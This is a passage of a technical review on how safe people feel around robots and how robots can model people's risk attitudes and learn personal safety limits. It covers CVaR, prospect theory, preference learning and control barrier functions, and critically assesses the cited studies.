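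Personality seems to affect what people tolerate more than what they prefer. Syrdal and colleagues found that extroverts liked the same approach directions as everyone else but were more tolerant of a robot approaching from behind. In the quiz experiment, people who scored higher on neuroticism felt less safe.

Gender differences vary with the robot and what it does. In a drone study by Yeh and colleagues, women stopped the drone at an average of 1.5 m away and men at 1.1 m. Takayama and Pantofaru found that women stood further than men from a robot that looked at their faces, but both came close when it looked at their legs. Hu and colleagues found no effect of gender on perceived safety in their study of an industrial robot.

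There is little evidence about how age affects feelings of safety, partly because so many participants are students. In a driving simulator study by Gold and colleagues, people over 60 trusted an automated car more than people under 30 did. This doesn't show that older people would feel safer around a robot at home, where a fall could injure them badly.

Claims about culture also rely on small samples. Eight of 16 people in a Chinese study brought a drone into their intimate zone, compared with seven of 19 in the American study it repeated. That gap could have disappeared if two or three people had acted differently. Fant-Male and Pieters report that people's preferences about social robots differ between cultures but also vary considerably within demographic groups. They found little research on culture in factories.

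The person's role in the encounter may matter as much as any of these traits. Woods and colleagues had a robot bring a snack to one person at a table while another person watched by live video. The person at the table preferred the robot to come from the front left or front right, but the person watching preferred straight ahead. Designers who test a robot's movements on video may therefore choose an approach that people in the room with it would not prefer.

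Knowing someone's group is no substitute for measuring how safe she feels, but a few ratings may not be enough to measure it. Suppose the woman's ratings of identical passes have a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale. The average of six ratings would then have a standard error of about 0.4, almost as large as the gap between casualties and bystanders in the evacuation experiment.

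### How feelings change over weeks

Fant-Male and Pieters separate differences between users from changes in one user over time, such as changes in stress or tiredness and growing skill. They report that people are more stressed when they first approach and program a robot, and that this stress falls with time.

Short experiments don't always find such a change. The students in Howell and colleagues' study usually reported no change in comfort from one round to the next. In the hallway study, average comfort stayed flat over five consecutive trials, whether the robot moved at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. The spread of ratings also stayed roughly constant, which the researchers took as a sign of consistent differences between people. They are probably right, but the spread would look the same if different people were uncomfortable each time.

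A person's preferences may change over several weeks. Koay and colleagues had 12 people interact with a mobile robot in eight sessions over five weeks, and by the end people let it come closer than they had at the start. They had also come to prefer talking with the robot to physical interaction. Preferences may settle after a while. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* describes a long-term study by Walters and colleagues in which approach distances remained relatively steady in the later sessions. A robot that measured someone's preferred distance only on the first day might keep using an outdated figure.

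Few studies measure how safe a person feels over a long period. Most of the experiments that Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed took minutes or hours and finished the same day. The review names three exceptions among 114 papers. These covered periods of up to two months, and two of them report on the same 12 people.

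## Modelling a person's attitude to uncertain harm

The personal exponent in the evacuation study combined how dangerous someone thought the robot was with how much danger they would accept. A refusal combines them too. Suppose people accept a robot's movement when

$$\hat{p}\,\hat{h} \le T,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability of harm they perceive, $\hat{h}$ is how bad they expect the harm to be, and $T$ is the most perceived risk they will tolerate for the benefit on offer. Set $\hat{h}$ to 1 for everyone. One worker perceives a probability of 0.10 and tolerates 0.05, so he refuses. Another perceives 0.01 and tolerates 0.005, so she refuses too. An engineer then convinces both of them that the true probability is 0.01. The first worker now accepts the movement. The second still refuses, because the engineer has told her nothing new.

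Watching these two workers for longer might never reveal the difference between them. If the first always overestimates the probability of harm tenfold, he accepts only movements whose true probability of harm is at most 0.005, as the second does. A third worker who judged the probability correctly and tolerated 0.05, but expected an injury ten times as bad, would also behave the same way. To tell the workers apart, someone has to ask them how likely and how bad they think the harm is, or give them the true figures and see whether their answers change.

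### Three ways to weigh an uncertain cost

Many people don't see a small chance of serious harm as equal to a larger chance of minor harm, even when multiplying probability by harm gives the same result for both. Suppose the woman in the workshop can choose how the robot brings her parts. On Route A, the robot goes round the far side of the shop and she always waits three minutes. On Route B, it passes her bench and she usually waits one minute, but on one trip in 20 it knocks over a tray and she spends another 20 minutes picking up parts. Route B therefore takes 1 minute of her time with probability 0.95 and 21 minutes with probability 0.05.

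**Expected cost** is the average cost over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For route B it is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 21 = 2$, a minute less than route A. Economists call someone who always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost *risk-neutral*.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, for a chosen $\alpha$. In the worst tenth of trips on route B, half end in a spill and half are ordinary, so the average is 11 and route A looks much better.

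| Worst fraction averaged ($\alpha$) | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all outcomes) | 3 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | A |
| 0.1 | 3 | 11 | A |
| 0.05 or less | 3 | 21 | A |

A common definition of CVaR, the average of all costs at or above a cut-off, goes wrong here. The cut-off for the worst tenth is one minute, and every trip costs at least that, so the definition returns the ordinary average of 2. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give a version that also works for a few separate outcomes:

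$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_r \left\{ r + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z - r,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the uncertain cost and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. For the worst tenth of route B, the minimum is at $r = 1$ and equals $1 + (0.05 \times 20)/0.1 = 11$.

CVaR is an example of a *coherent risk measure*, a way of turning an uncertain cost, such as a route's travel time, into one number that satisfies four conditions. A route that never takes longer than another, whatever happens, can't count as riskier. Adding one minute to every outcome adds one minute to the risk. Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and two uncertain costs together are never riskier than the sum of their separate risks. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) uses these measures to model people. The doubling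 condition is a strong assumption, since someone may happily gamble with two minutes but be cautious with two hours.

Every coherent risk measure is also the highest average cost over some set of probabilities:

$$R(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

Singh and colleagues call the set $\mathcal{P}$ the *risk envelope*. For someone who averages the worst tenth, the envelope allows the chance of a spill to be as high as $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, which gives $0.5 \times 21 + 0.5 \times 1 = 11$ again. For someone who averages the worst half, the highest chance is 0.1. This person may know that one trip in 20 ends in a spill, but values the two routes exactly like a risk-neutral person who thinks one in ten does. As with the two workers, a cautious attitude and a pessimistic belief can produce identical choices.

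The envelope can also represent a dislike of unknown odds, which people face when they meet an unfamiliar robot. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that Singh and colleagues describe, people preferred drawing from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to drawing from one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black paid $10. No single guess about the mixture can explain both preferences, but a worst-case calculation can. The unknown urn might hold no balls of the paying colour, so its worst average payoff is $0, against $5 for the other urn.

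**Cumulative prospect theory**, from behavioural economics, changes both the costs and the probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built it into a robot's model of its human partner. For losses, a cost $c$ feels like $\lambda c^{\beta}$, and the probability $p$ of the worst outcome gets the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\bigl(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\bigr)^{1/\delta}}.$$

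When $\delta$ is below 1, small probabilities get extra weight. With an illustrative $\delta$ of 0.7, the 5% chance of a spill counts as about 11%, and the ordinary trips get the remaining 89%. If $\beta$ is 1, route B then feels like 3.18 minutes, so the person slightly prefers route A.

Her choice depends on $\beta$ as well as the extra weight she gives the spill. If $\beta$ is 0.88, a loss of 21 minutes feels only 14.6 times as bad as a loss of one. Route B then scores 2.48 and route A 2.63, so she goes back to choosing B. The parameter $\lambda$, which measures how much more losses matter than gains, doesn't affect her choice because both routes involve only losses.

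It starts to matter if she compares outcomes with what she is used to. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe this comparison level as a *reference point*, which might be the status quo or a recent expectation. If she expects to wait three minutes, route A is neither a gain nor a loss, while route B usually saves her two minutes and occasionally loses her 18. With true probabilities and no bending of the costs, route B is worth

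$$0.95 \times 2 - \lambda \times 0.05 \times 18 = 1.9 - 0.9\lambda,$$

which is negative if $\lambda$ is above about 2.1. Someone who gave losses 2.5 times the weight of gains would therefore stay with route A if she was used to it. If she counted every minute of waiting as a loss, she would choose route B.

### Inferring a driver's attitude

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs that would explain a person's choices. It usually assumes that people minimise their average cost, so the only available explanation for a driver's caution is that she minds collisions more than other people do. Singh and colleagues tried to infer both the costs and the risk envelope.

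Singh and colleagues' simplest method assumes that the costs are known. It starts with every possible set of probabilities and removes those that don't fit what the person did. In the workshop, choosing route A over route B implies that the highest chance of a spill in the woman's envelope, $q$, satisfies $1 + 20q \ge 3$, so $q$ is at least 0.1. If she then chose route B over a route that always took five minutes, $q$ could be at most 0.2. A similar argument applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to brake. If a driver braked by the best amount for her, braking slightly more or less would not have reduced the risk as she saw it. The method uses a linear program to turn that condition into a boundary, and discards the probabilities beyond it. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20 choices.

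Real driving involves a series of decisions, and nobody knows the driver's costs in advance. Here Singh and colleagues describe the cost as a weighted sum of features, including the gap between the cars, their relative speed and how abruptly the driver accelerates. They assume the driver picks a plan $u$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\theta R(u)}$, where $R(u)$ is the risk she assigns to the plan and $\theta$ is how consistently she picks the least risky one. The method then finds the weights and the envelope that make her actual driving most probable. This version lacks the mathematical guarantees of the simpler one.

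The researchers tested the model on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute used to fit the model and another used to test it.

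Singh and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the true probabilities. Their model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers. Its errors were 2.6% to 22% smaller, with an average reduction of 10.6%.

The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car. This driver's fitted envelope put the probability that the leading car would brake between about 0.5 and 0.85, well above the true 0.3. At one point the driver came within four car lengths and braked. The risk-sensitive model had given the driver's braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model had predicted that the gap would shrink further. The risk-sensitive model did worse at a few moments, but the cars were then five or six lengths apart, so a wrong prediction mattered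 less. It improved least for a driver who followed at about three car lengths and whose envelope showed no particular bias.

These results don't establish that the drivers differed in their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral driver who believed the leading car would brake 60% of the time would also hang back. The comparison model couldn't represent such a driver, because it had to use the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. A fairer comparison would have estimated the risk-neutral model's probabilities from the drivers' behaviour. The researchers could also have asked the drivers how often they thought the leading car braked.

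One driver's envelope is hard to interpret as a belief. It assigned a very low probability to the leading car braking, yet the driver often slowed down early. Singh and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the leading car would accelerate, which seems an odd reason to brake. The model still predicted this driver's following distance 13.3% better than the risk-neutral model did, so a model can predict people's behaviour well without describing what they think.

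### Predicting cautious choices

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for returning the car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions left this chance out, some stated it, and others reported how many of 380 earlier cars had met a red light. Half of the questions had an eight-second time limit, and the rest had no limit.

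Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was cheaper on average. They chose the better option 93% of the time when it was better by a wide margin, so they weren't answering carelessly. In the fitted model, they overestimate the chance of a red light. But some of them had just read the correct figure, and most of those still stopped. They may have given the 5% extra weight. They may also have disliked running a red light for reasons beyond the $500 ticket, such as the danger of a crash.

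In a second online study, 50 people chose which of two towers to build from cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most people preferred the stable tower despite its slightly lower average.

In both studies, the model based on prospect theory matched people's choices more closely than a *noisily rational* model, which assumes that people usually choose the higher average reward but make random mistakes. With two options, the noisily rational model can never give the one with the lower average reward a probability above one half, so it could not reproduce a majority for the stable tower. A model based on CVaR could also have reproduced that majority. Kwon and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the same group choices they had used to fit it. The studies are good evidence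 that people don't simply maximise average reward, but they don't show that prospect theory is the right explanation or that it can predict one person's choices.

The researchers then tested whether better predictions would help a real robot. Ten people from Stanford practised stacking cups with a robot arm ten times, then built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational model predicted that they would build the unstable one, so the robot using it often reached for the cup they wanted and had to change its plan. People finished sooner with the prospect theory robot and rated it as more efficient, although their preference for working with it was not quite statistically significant.

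The arm also travelled a shorter distance when it used prospect theory. Kwon and colleagues treat this as a sign of greater safety, because the arm took longer paths after getting in someone's way, but they report no measurements of contact or force. The experiment also didn't include a robot that only remembered which tower each person had built during practice, which might have done as well.

Prospect theory also requires more information than a robot may have. Kwon and colleagues note that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. They add that the extra parameters can fit random variation if the robot has seen only a few choices. In the workshop, the robot would have to know how often it knocks over the tray and how much the woman minds.

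### Choosing informative questions

Cheng and colleagues point out that if every outcome has one of only two costs, everyone prefers the option that makes the worse one less likely, so a robot can't learn a person's attitude to risk from that choice. Asked to choose between a 1% and a 2% chance of the same bump, the woman would choose 1% whether she was cautious or bold. To learn her attitude, the robot needs to offer choices with at least three levels of cost, such as the 1, 3 and 21 minutes of the two delivery routes.

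Their method keeps a list of attitudes that the person might have and asks questions on which the likely ones disagree. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the woman judging a route by the average of its worst quarter of outcomes and by the average of its worst three quarters. Route B would be as bad as a certain delay of 5 minutes in the first case and 2.33 minutes in the second. Asking her to choose between route B and a certain delay of three minutes would separate the two possibilities, because she would choose the certain delay only in the first case. Offering a certain delay of six minutes would be useless, because she would choose route B either way.

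If she chooses the three minutes, someone who averaged the worst three quarters would regard that as a mistake of 0.67 minutes. This amount is the *regret*. The method multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-k \times \text{regret}}$, where $k$ controls how strongly each answer changes the weights. With $k$ set to 3, the probability that she averages the worst quarter rises from 0.50 to 0.88 after one answer. In simulations, Cheng and colleagues identified an attitude much faster with questions designed in this way than with random ones. Their proofs assume that the true attitude is on the list and that the person never chooses badly, and they have not tried the method on real people.

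*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier adapted the driving method so that the leading car could choose its manoeuvres, favouring those likely to reveal untested parts of the driver's envelope. In simulations with six randomly generated decision-makers, this version learned faster and more consistently than the original.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the two versions directly with human drivers, but looked back at one continuous session to see whether their method would have favoured the manoeuvre that proved most informative. The driver had kept a high speed for about four seconds while closing in on the car ahead, which suggested that the driver didn't expect it to brake. At that point the method would have given the leading car a probability of 0.42 for accelerating, 0.38 for keeping its speed and 0.20 for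 braking, which only mildly supports the method.

Outside a simulator, the most informative manoeuvre may also be dangerous. A car that braked hard to see how the driver behind would react could cause a crash. A workshop robot could instead ask users about hypothetical routes, although people may accept more risk of a spill when it is hypothetical.

### Whether an attitude carries over to another task

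These methods are useful only if a person's attitude lasts long enough to measure and use. Chen and colleagues avoided comparing sessions partly because drivers tended to change their style from one session to the next to do better. They also acknowledge that people can reassess risk as they watch what happens. If the envelope partly reflects a driver's beliefs, it should change too, because a driver who has seen the leading car brake many times has learned something about that car.

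Singh and colleagues suggest estimating a person's costs and envelope separately, so that a robot could apply the same envelope to a task with different costs. Their experiment couldn't test this, because both minutes of recorded driving involved the same task. An envelope learned from driving also can't be applied directly to a machine such as a robot arm, because it consists of probabilities that a car ahead will brake or change lanes. The fraction $\alpha$ in CVaR is easier to transfer because it doesn't refer to particular events, but people may not use the same fraction in every setting.

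Ratliff and Mazumdar give a reason to doubt that they do. They note that people can be cautious or daring depending on how they frame a decision, and that experiments with single choices typically find caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. Prospect theory can produce this reversal with the same parameters. With an exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, 20 certain points are worth 14.0 and a one-in-five chance of 105 points is worth 12.0, so a person takes the certain points. If the numbers are minutes lost instead of points won, the gamble feels less bad than the certain loss, so the same person gambles. A robot that judged the woman's attitude from a game played for points might therefore misjudge how she would trade a certain delay against a possible spill.

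Tolerance may also depend on the hazard. In the survey described earlier, respondents rated handguns as riskier than motor vehicles but accepted handguns more readily. A single attitude to every risk can't easily explain this.

A direct test would estimate each person's $\alpha$ from choices between delivery routes, use it to predict how close they would let a robot arm come during a handover, and repeat both tasks several weeks later. Each time, the researchers would have to ask people how likely they thought a collision was, because someone who had only learned that the arm was reliable would otherwise seem to have become bolder.

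### Predicting a choice and choosing for someone

Ratliff and Mazumdar distinguish *descriptive* models, which represent how people decide, from *normative* ones, which represent how they ought to. A robot designed to keep out of a person's way needs a descriptive model. Kwon and colleagues' robot could predict that someone would build the stable tower without itself being cautious, and they emphasise that this differs from making a robot always avoid risk. An accurate prediction of a person's choices doesn't settle how much risk the robot should expose that person to.

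An automated car could use Singh and colleagues' method to copy the participant who followed at three car lengths. That driver had a foot near the brake and knew a simulated crash would hurt nobody. As a passenger in a real car, the same person would have less control and might want a longer gap. A person's own driving may therefore be a poor guide to the risk they would accept from a machine.

A robot that copies a person's choices can also copy their mistakes. Suppose the woman chooses route A because she thinks the robot knocks over the tray on one in five trips along route B. Route B would then take up five minutes of her time on average, so her choice makes sense given what she believes. But if the true figure is one in 20, a robot that kept using route A because she had chosen it before would waste an average of one minute of her time per trip. She might change her mind if the robot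 told her the true figure.

She might also stay with route A because she hates searching the floor for small parts. Prospect theory might then describe her as overweighting a small probability, but she would not be wrong about the probability, and a better average outcome would be a weak reason to overrule her. The participants who knew that the chance of a red light was 5% and still stopped may have had similar reasons.

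Her choice should also count for less when someone else would be harmed. If the tray belongs to a colleague at the next bench, he loses 20 minutes when it falls. Even if the robot can predict perfectly that she will choose route B, it can't infer from this whether he would accept that route.

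## Learning a person's limits from feedback

A robot that can predict someone's choices still has to learn which movements to rule out. People can teach it by comparing movements, demonstrating them, or correcting the robot as it moves. An engineer then has to decide whether the robot should treat this feedback as a penalty or as a limit.

### Costs and constraints

Suppose the woman in the workshop asks the robot to stay at least 1.5 m away from her. An engineer could program this as a penalty, with each closer pass counting as ten extra seconds of travel. The robot would take a four-second detour to keep its distance. But if a pallet blocked that route and the next detour took 30 seconds, it would drive past her at 1.2 m.

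The engineer could instead program a *safety constraint*, a condition the robot's controller must satisfy regardless of its other objectives. The robot would then take the 30-second detour, or wait if there was no other route.

When a person objects to how a robot moves, she may be expressing a preference that the robot can weigh against other goals, or a limit that it should always respect. If the whine of the motors annoys her, she may put up with it when she urgently needs a part. If she is afraid of being hit, she may not want the robot to weigh her fear against a late delivery. Engineers need to distinguish the two, because a robot that treats every preference as a constraint may have no permitted way to do its job.

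### Choosing between two movements

A simple way to learn a cost is to show someone two movements and ask which she prefers. The usual model of her answer, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each movement a score $R$ and assumes that she picks movement $A$ over movement $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}},$$

where $\beta$ is how consistently she picks the one with the higher score.

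Suppose the robot can pass the woman at 1.2 m in 10 seconds or at 2 m in 13 seconds. A close pass might bother her as much as one extra second of waiting or as much as five, and the robot starts by assigning each possibility a probability of 0.50. If the score is minus the total time and discomfort in seconds, the close pass scores −11 or −15 and the distant one −13. With $\beta$ at 0.5, she would choose the distant pass with probability 0.27 if closeness bothers her as much as one second of waiting, and 0.73 if it bothers her as much as five. If she chooses it, the probability of the five-second case rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second identical answer raises it to 0.88. If her answers were less consistent, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the robot would need ten identical answers to reach 0.88.

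A person's answers can't establish a limit that nothing may outweigh, no matter how many questions she answers. If she always chooses to have the robot pass at a distance, despite the delay, the robot learns only that closeness bothers her more than the longest delay it has offered.

Her answers also don't show how much worse one movement is than another. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives a small example with one good route, one bad route and one slightly worse than the bad one. Even with all three comparisons, the usual model failed to capture that the good route was far better than the other two. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore ask people to sort movements into groups and compare the gaps between the groups. The model then subtracts a margin from the score of the preferred movement.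 Normally, a preference has a probability of 0.9 when the two scores, multiplied by $\beta$, differ by about 2.2. With a margin of 3, they must differ by about 5.2.

In one simulation, a point moved around two forbidden regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. The estimated penalties became more accurate once the model included the fact that the gap between bad and very bad movements was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. But software generated the movements, and the figure of four came from the true penalties, so the simulation didn't test whether people can judge such gaps. Papadimitriou and Brown also treat their constraints as "soft". A robot would enter the region with the penalty of 10 whenever doing so gained it more than 10 points, so in this report's terms it has learned a cost.

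### Demonstrations and labels

Demonstrations show the robot an acceptable movement, but they rarely show where the limit is, because few people will demonstrate something they consider dangerous. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that infer the limit by treating more efficient movements as unsafe if the person could have made them but didn't. Suppose a woman pushes a trolley past a colleague at a distance of 2 m, when a straight line would have taken it past him at 1 m. The robot might infer that 1 m is too close, even though she was only avoiding a cable on the floor.

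Asking for labels removes some of this guesswork. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes that users demonstrate movements and label them safe, risky or unsafe. The robot would learn a personal safety filter from the labels and apply it alongside the ordinary safety filters for the robot and the task. If the robot had to satisfy all of these filters, a user's labels could make it more cautious but could not override a physical limit.

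The robot could also perform the movements itself, perhaps using examples from earlier users, and ask the user only for labels. It might need as many examples, but each would take the user less time. As the user gained experience, she could relabel old examples instead of starting again. She could begin with those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where she is most likely to have changed her mind.

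Prabhakar and Billard recommend separate filters for different tasks, since someone may feel differently about the same robot arm when it is pouring water and when it is cleaning a surface. They also warn that too much caution can make a robot inefficient and so put people off it. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how many labels people would have to give or whether people would keep those labels up to date.

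### Corrections of direction

Xie and colleagues' own method learns a constraint when people push the robot or press a key. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The planner minimises

$$B = J - \gamma \ln(-g_\theta).$$

Here $J$ is the task cost, $\gamma$ is a small positive number, and $g_\theta$ is negative while the plan stays within the person's limit, which is defined by the unknown numbers $\theta$. As the plan approaches the limit, $-g_\theta$ shrinks towards zero and the second term grows without bound, so no reduction in task time can make up for crossing the limit.

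Suppose $\theta$ is the minimum distance the woman wants, so that $g_\theta = \theta - d$ when the next step would put the robot at distance $d$. The robot starts with every value from 0.5 to 2.5 m and tries the middle one, 1.5 m. While it is still 3 m away, she pushes it back. The method ignores how hard she pushes, and assumes only that the push improves the plan under her own limit. The plan was already the best one for a limit of 1.5 m. Pushing the robot back improves it only if

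$$\frac{\gamma}{d - \theta} \ge \frac{\gamma}{d - 1.5},$$

which means that $\theta$ is at least 1.5 m. The robot discards everything smaller and tries 2 m. If she then pulls it towards her because it is keeping too far away, it discards everything above 2 m and tries 1.75 m.

The method also assumes that people correct a robot before it crosses their limit and press an emergency stop if they are too late. If the woman first pushed the robot back when it was about to reach 1.8 m, the method would keep only limits between 1.5 and 1.8 m. If her limit was actually 2 m, the method would have discarded the correct value, and no later correction could restore it.

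Most limits take more than one number to describe. For these, the method uses a weighted sum of several features of the plan. The weights are unknown, and each correction cuts the space of possible weights with two flat boundaries. The robot next tries the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space, so that a cut in any direction removes a substantial part of it. According to Xie and colleagues' proof, a correction removes at least a tenth of the space when there are ten weights. If the true limit lies outside the starting range, the estimates drift towards the edge. For example, if a woman wanted 3 m but the range ended at 2.5 m, the estimate would move towards 2.5 m, and the engineers would see that their range was too narrow.

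Fifteen people from Arizona State University tested the method. They steered a simulated drone through a gate and a simulated arm through a slot, and taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it.

| Task | Corrections made by | Trials | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Keyboard | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm | Keyboard | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
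| Real arm | Pushing the arm | 75 | 84.0% | 6.88 |

The drone had to fly through the gate six times in a row, and the real arm had to get more than 50 g of water into the sink. Participants could make up to 25 corrections in a simulated trial and 15 in a real one. The averages leave out failed trials, so they understate how many corrections participants made. Xie and colleagues say failures came mainly from corrections in the wrong direction. In one failed trial, a participant told the drone to go up when it needed to go down, and couldn't recover.

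The study shows that novices can teach a robot a constraint with a manageable number of corrections. However, the participants could see the gate and the slot and were all teaching the same physical limits, so the study doesn't show that the robot can learn what makes someone feel safe.

The drone also learned only part of its limit. All the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the top edge, and it learned almost nothing about the bottom edge. Similarly, a workshop robot that always passed the woman on her left could learn how much room she wants on that side but not on her right.

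### Changing the approach without moving the boundary

A person may be happy with where a robot stops but not with how fast it gets there. A *control barrier function* lets a controller treat these separately. It is a function $h$ that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may let $h$ fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as the boundary gets nearer:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

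Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number called the gain, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CVaR. At each moment, the controller chooses the permitted command closest to the one the robot had planned.

Suppose the workshop robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the woman while she stands still. Then $h = d - 0.5$, and the robot's approach speed must not exceed $\alpha h$. The table compares two values of the gain $\alpha$ with the conventional speed limit described earlier, which allows for her suddenly walking towards the robot.

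| Distance | Limit with $\alpha = 1$ | Limit with $\alpha = 0.3$ | Conventional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.93 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.21 m/s |

The woman could choose either gain, because both keep the boundary at 0.5 m. If the robot always moves as fast as its gain allows, it takes 2.3 seconds to get from 1.5 m to 0.6 m with a gain of 1, and 7.7 seconds with a gain of 0.3. At 1.5 m, however, a gain of 1 allows slightly more speed than the conventional rule, so the robot should calculate both speed limits and obey the lower one.

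The gains she can choose from also depend on the robot's brakes. With a gain of 2, the robot could travel at 2 m/s when it was 1.5 m away. Its brakes slow it by about 1.67 m/s every second, so it would need 1.2 m to stop and would cross the boundary by 0.2 m. A low gain can also be hard to satisfy. If she walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.5 m away, it would have to back away at 0.6 m/s with a gain of 1 and at 1.3 m/s with a gain of 0.3.

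### Learning gains from touch

In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) learn gains from the forces an operator wants to feel when steering a drone. The operator holds a stylus that pushes back as the drone approaches an obstacle. The force is proportional to the difference between the operator's command and the command that would satisfy the barrier condition.

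After a flight, the operator replays the recording and makes the force stronger or weaker at a few moments. The system fills in the forces between those moments and searches for gains that reproduce the edited forces. It can learn different gains for different kinds of obstacle, so an operator could ask for a strong push near pedestrians and a gentle one near trees.

In a recorded simulator flight, the learned gains reduced the mean squared difference between the generated and preferred forces by 23.1%. Using the same pair of gains for all obstacles reduced it by 19.4%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on treating obstacles differently. The researchers measured the improvement on the same 358 moments they had used for learning, so the result doesn't show how well the gains would match the operator's preferences on a new flight. In a demonstration with a real drone and three obstacles,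 the force after learning was stronger near one obstacle, weaker near another and absent near the third, as the operator had asked.

Zhang and Tron don't report how many people tested the system, and they leave a user study to future work. The results show that the software can adjust forces in the requested direction, but not that people find the adjustments useful or feel safer.

The system also doesn't enforce the boundary. The drone follows the operator's command even when the stylus pushes the other way, so an operator who turns off the force near an obstacle loses a warning.

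Using such gains to control a drone directly would require an extra check. Because the operator's command sets the drone's acceleration, the barrier condition needs two gains:

$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h.$$

Zhang and Tron keep both gains positive and below a maximum, but positive gains alone don't guarantee that the drone stays outside the boundary. If both gains equal 1, a drone that starts at rest 1 m outside the boundary could satisfy the condition and still cross it by about 16 cm. Making $k_2^2$ at least $4k_1$ prevents this for a drone that starts at rest. A system that learned gains from people's preferences would have to reject any pair that fails this check.

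### Margins based on prediction error

A robot may also need to keep further away because it can't predict what someone will do. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, add a margin $\lambda$ to the barrier condition, which in the workshop example becomes

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge \lambda.$$

To choose the margin, they simulate encounters and calculate the left-hand side twice, once from predictions of people's movements and once from how the simulated people actually move. They pick the smallest margin that keeps the average error beyond it below a set level. A neural network then learns to estimate a suitable margin from the current situation.

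The robot's speed limit is now $\alpha h - \lambda$. With a gain $\alpha$ of 1 and a margin $\lambda$ of 0.2 m/s, the workshop robot could approach at 0.8 m/s from 1.5 m away and would have to stop at 0.7 m. The margin both slows the approach and moves the stopping point.

In 500 simulated trips through a crowd, the robot collided in 3.0% of trips with the changing margin, compared with 38.8% with a controller that ignored uncertainty. It also reached its goal less often, in 84.8% of trips instead of 96.4%. A fixed margin did worse than the changing margin on both measures, with collisions in 10.2% of trips and only 31.6% reaching the goal.

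Robots with the changing margin still violated the safety condition in 53.2% of trips, usually without a collision. The method's guarantee covers one step at a time, and the small risks at each step add up over a trip. If each tenth of a second carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, 55% of eight-second encounters would include at least one.

These margins adapt to how predictably a person moves, not to how much room the person wants. Someone who wanders unpredictably gets more room even if he doesn't want it, while a frightened person who stands still may get less because she is easy to predict. A robot could use both methods, setting the margin from its prediction errors and the gain from the person's feedback.

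### Personal constraints within fixed ones

A robot usually has several safe ways to do a task. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), the robot uses that freedom to suit the user's preferences. Engineers first write constraints that every plan must satisfy, such as that the arm doesn't hit anything and can reach where it needs to go. The robot then learns further constraints from the user and looks for a plan that satisfies both sets.

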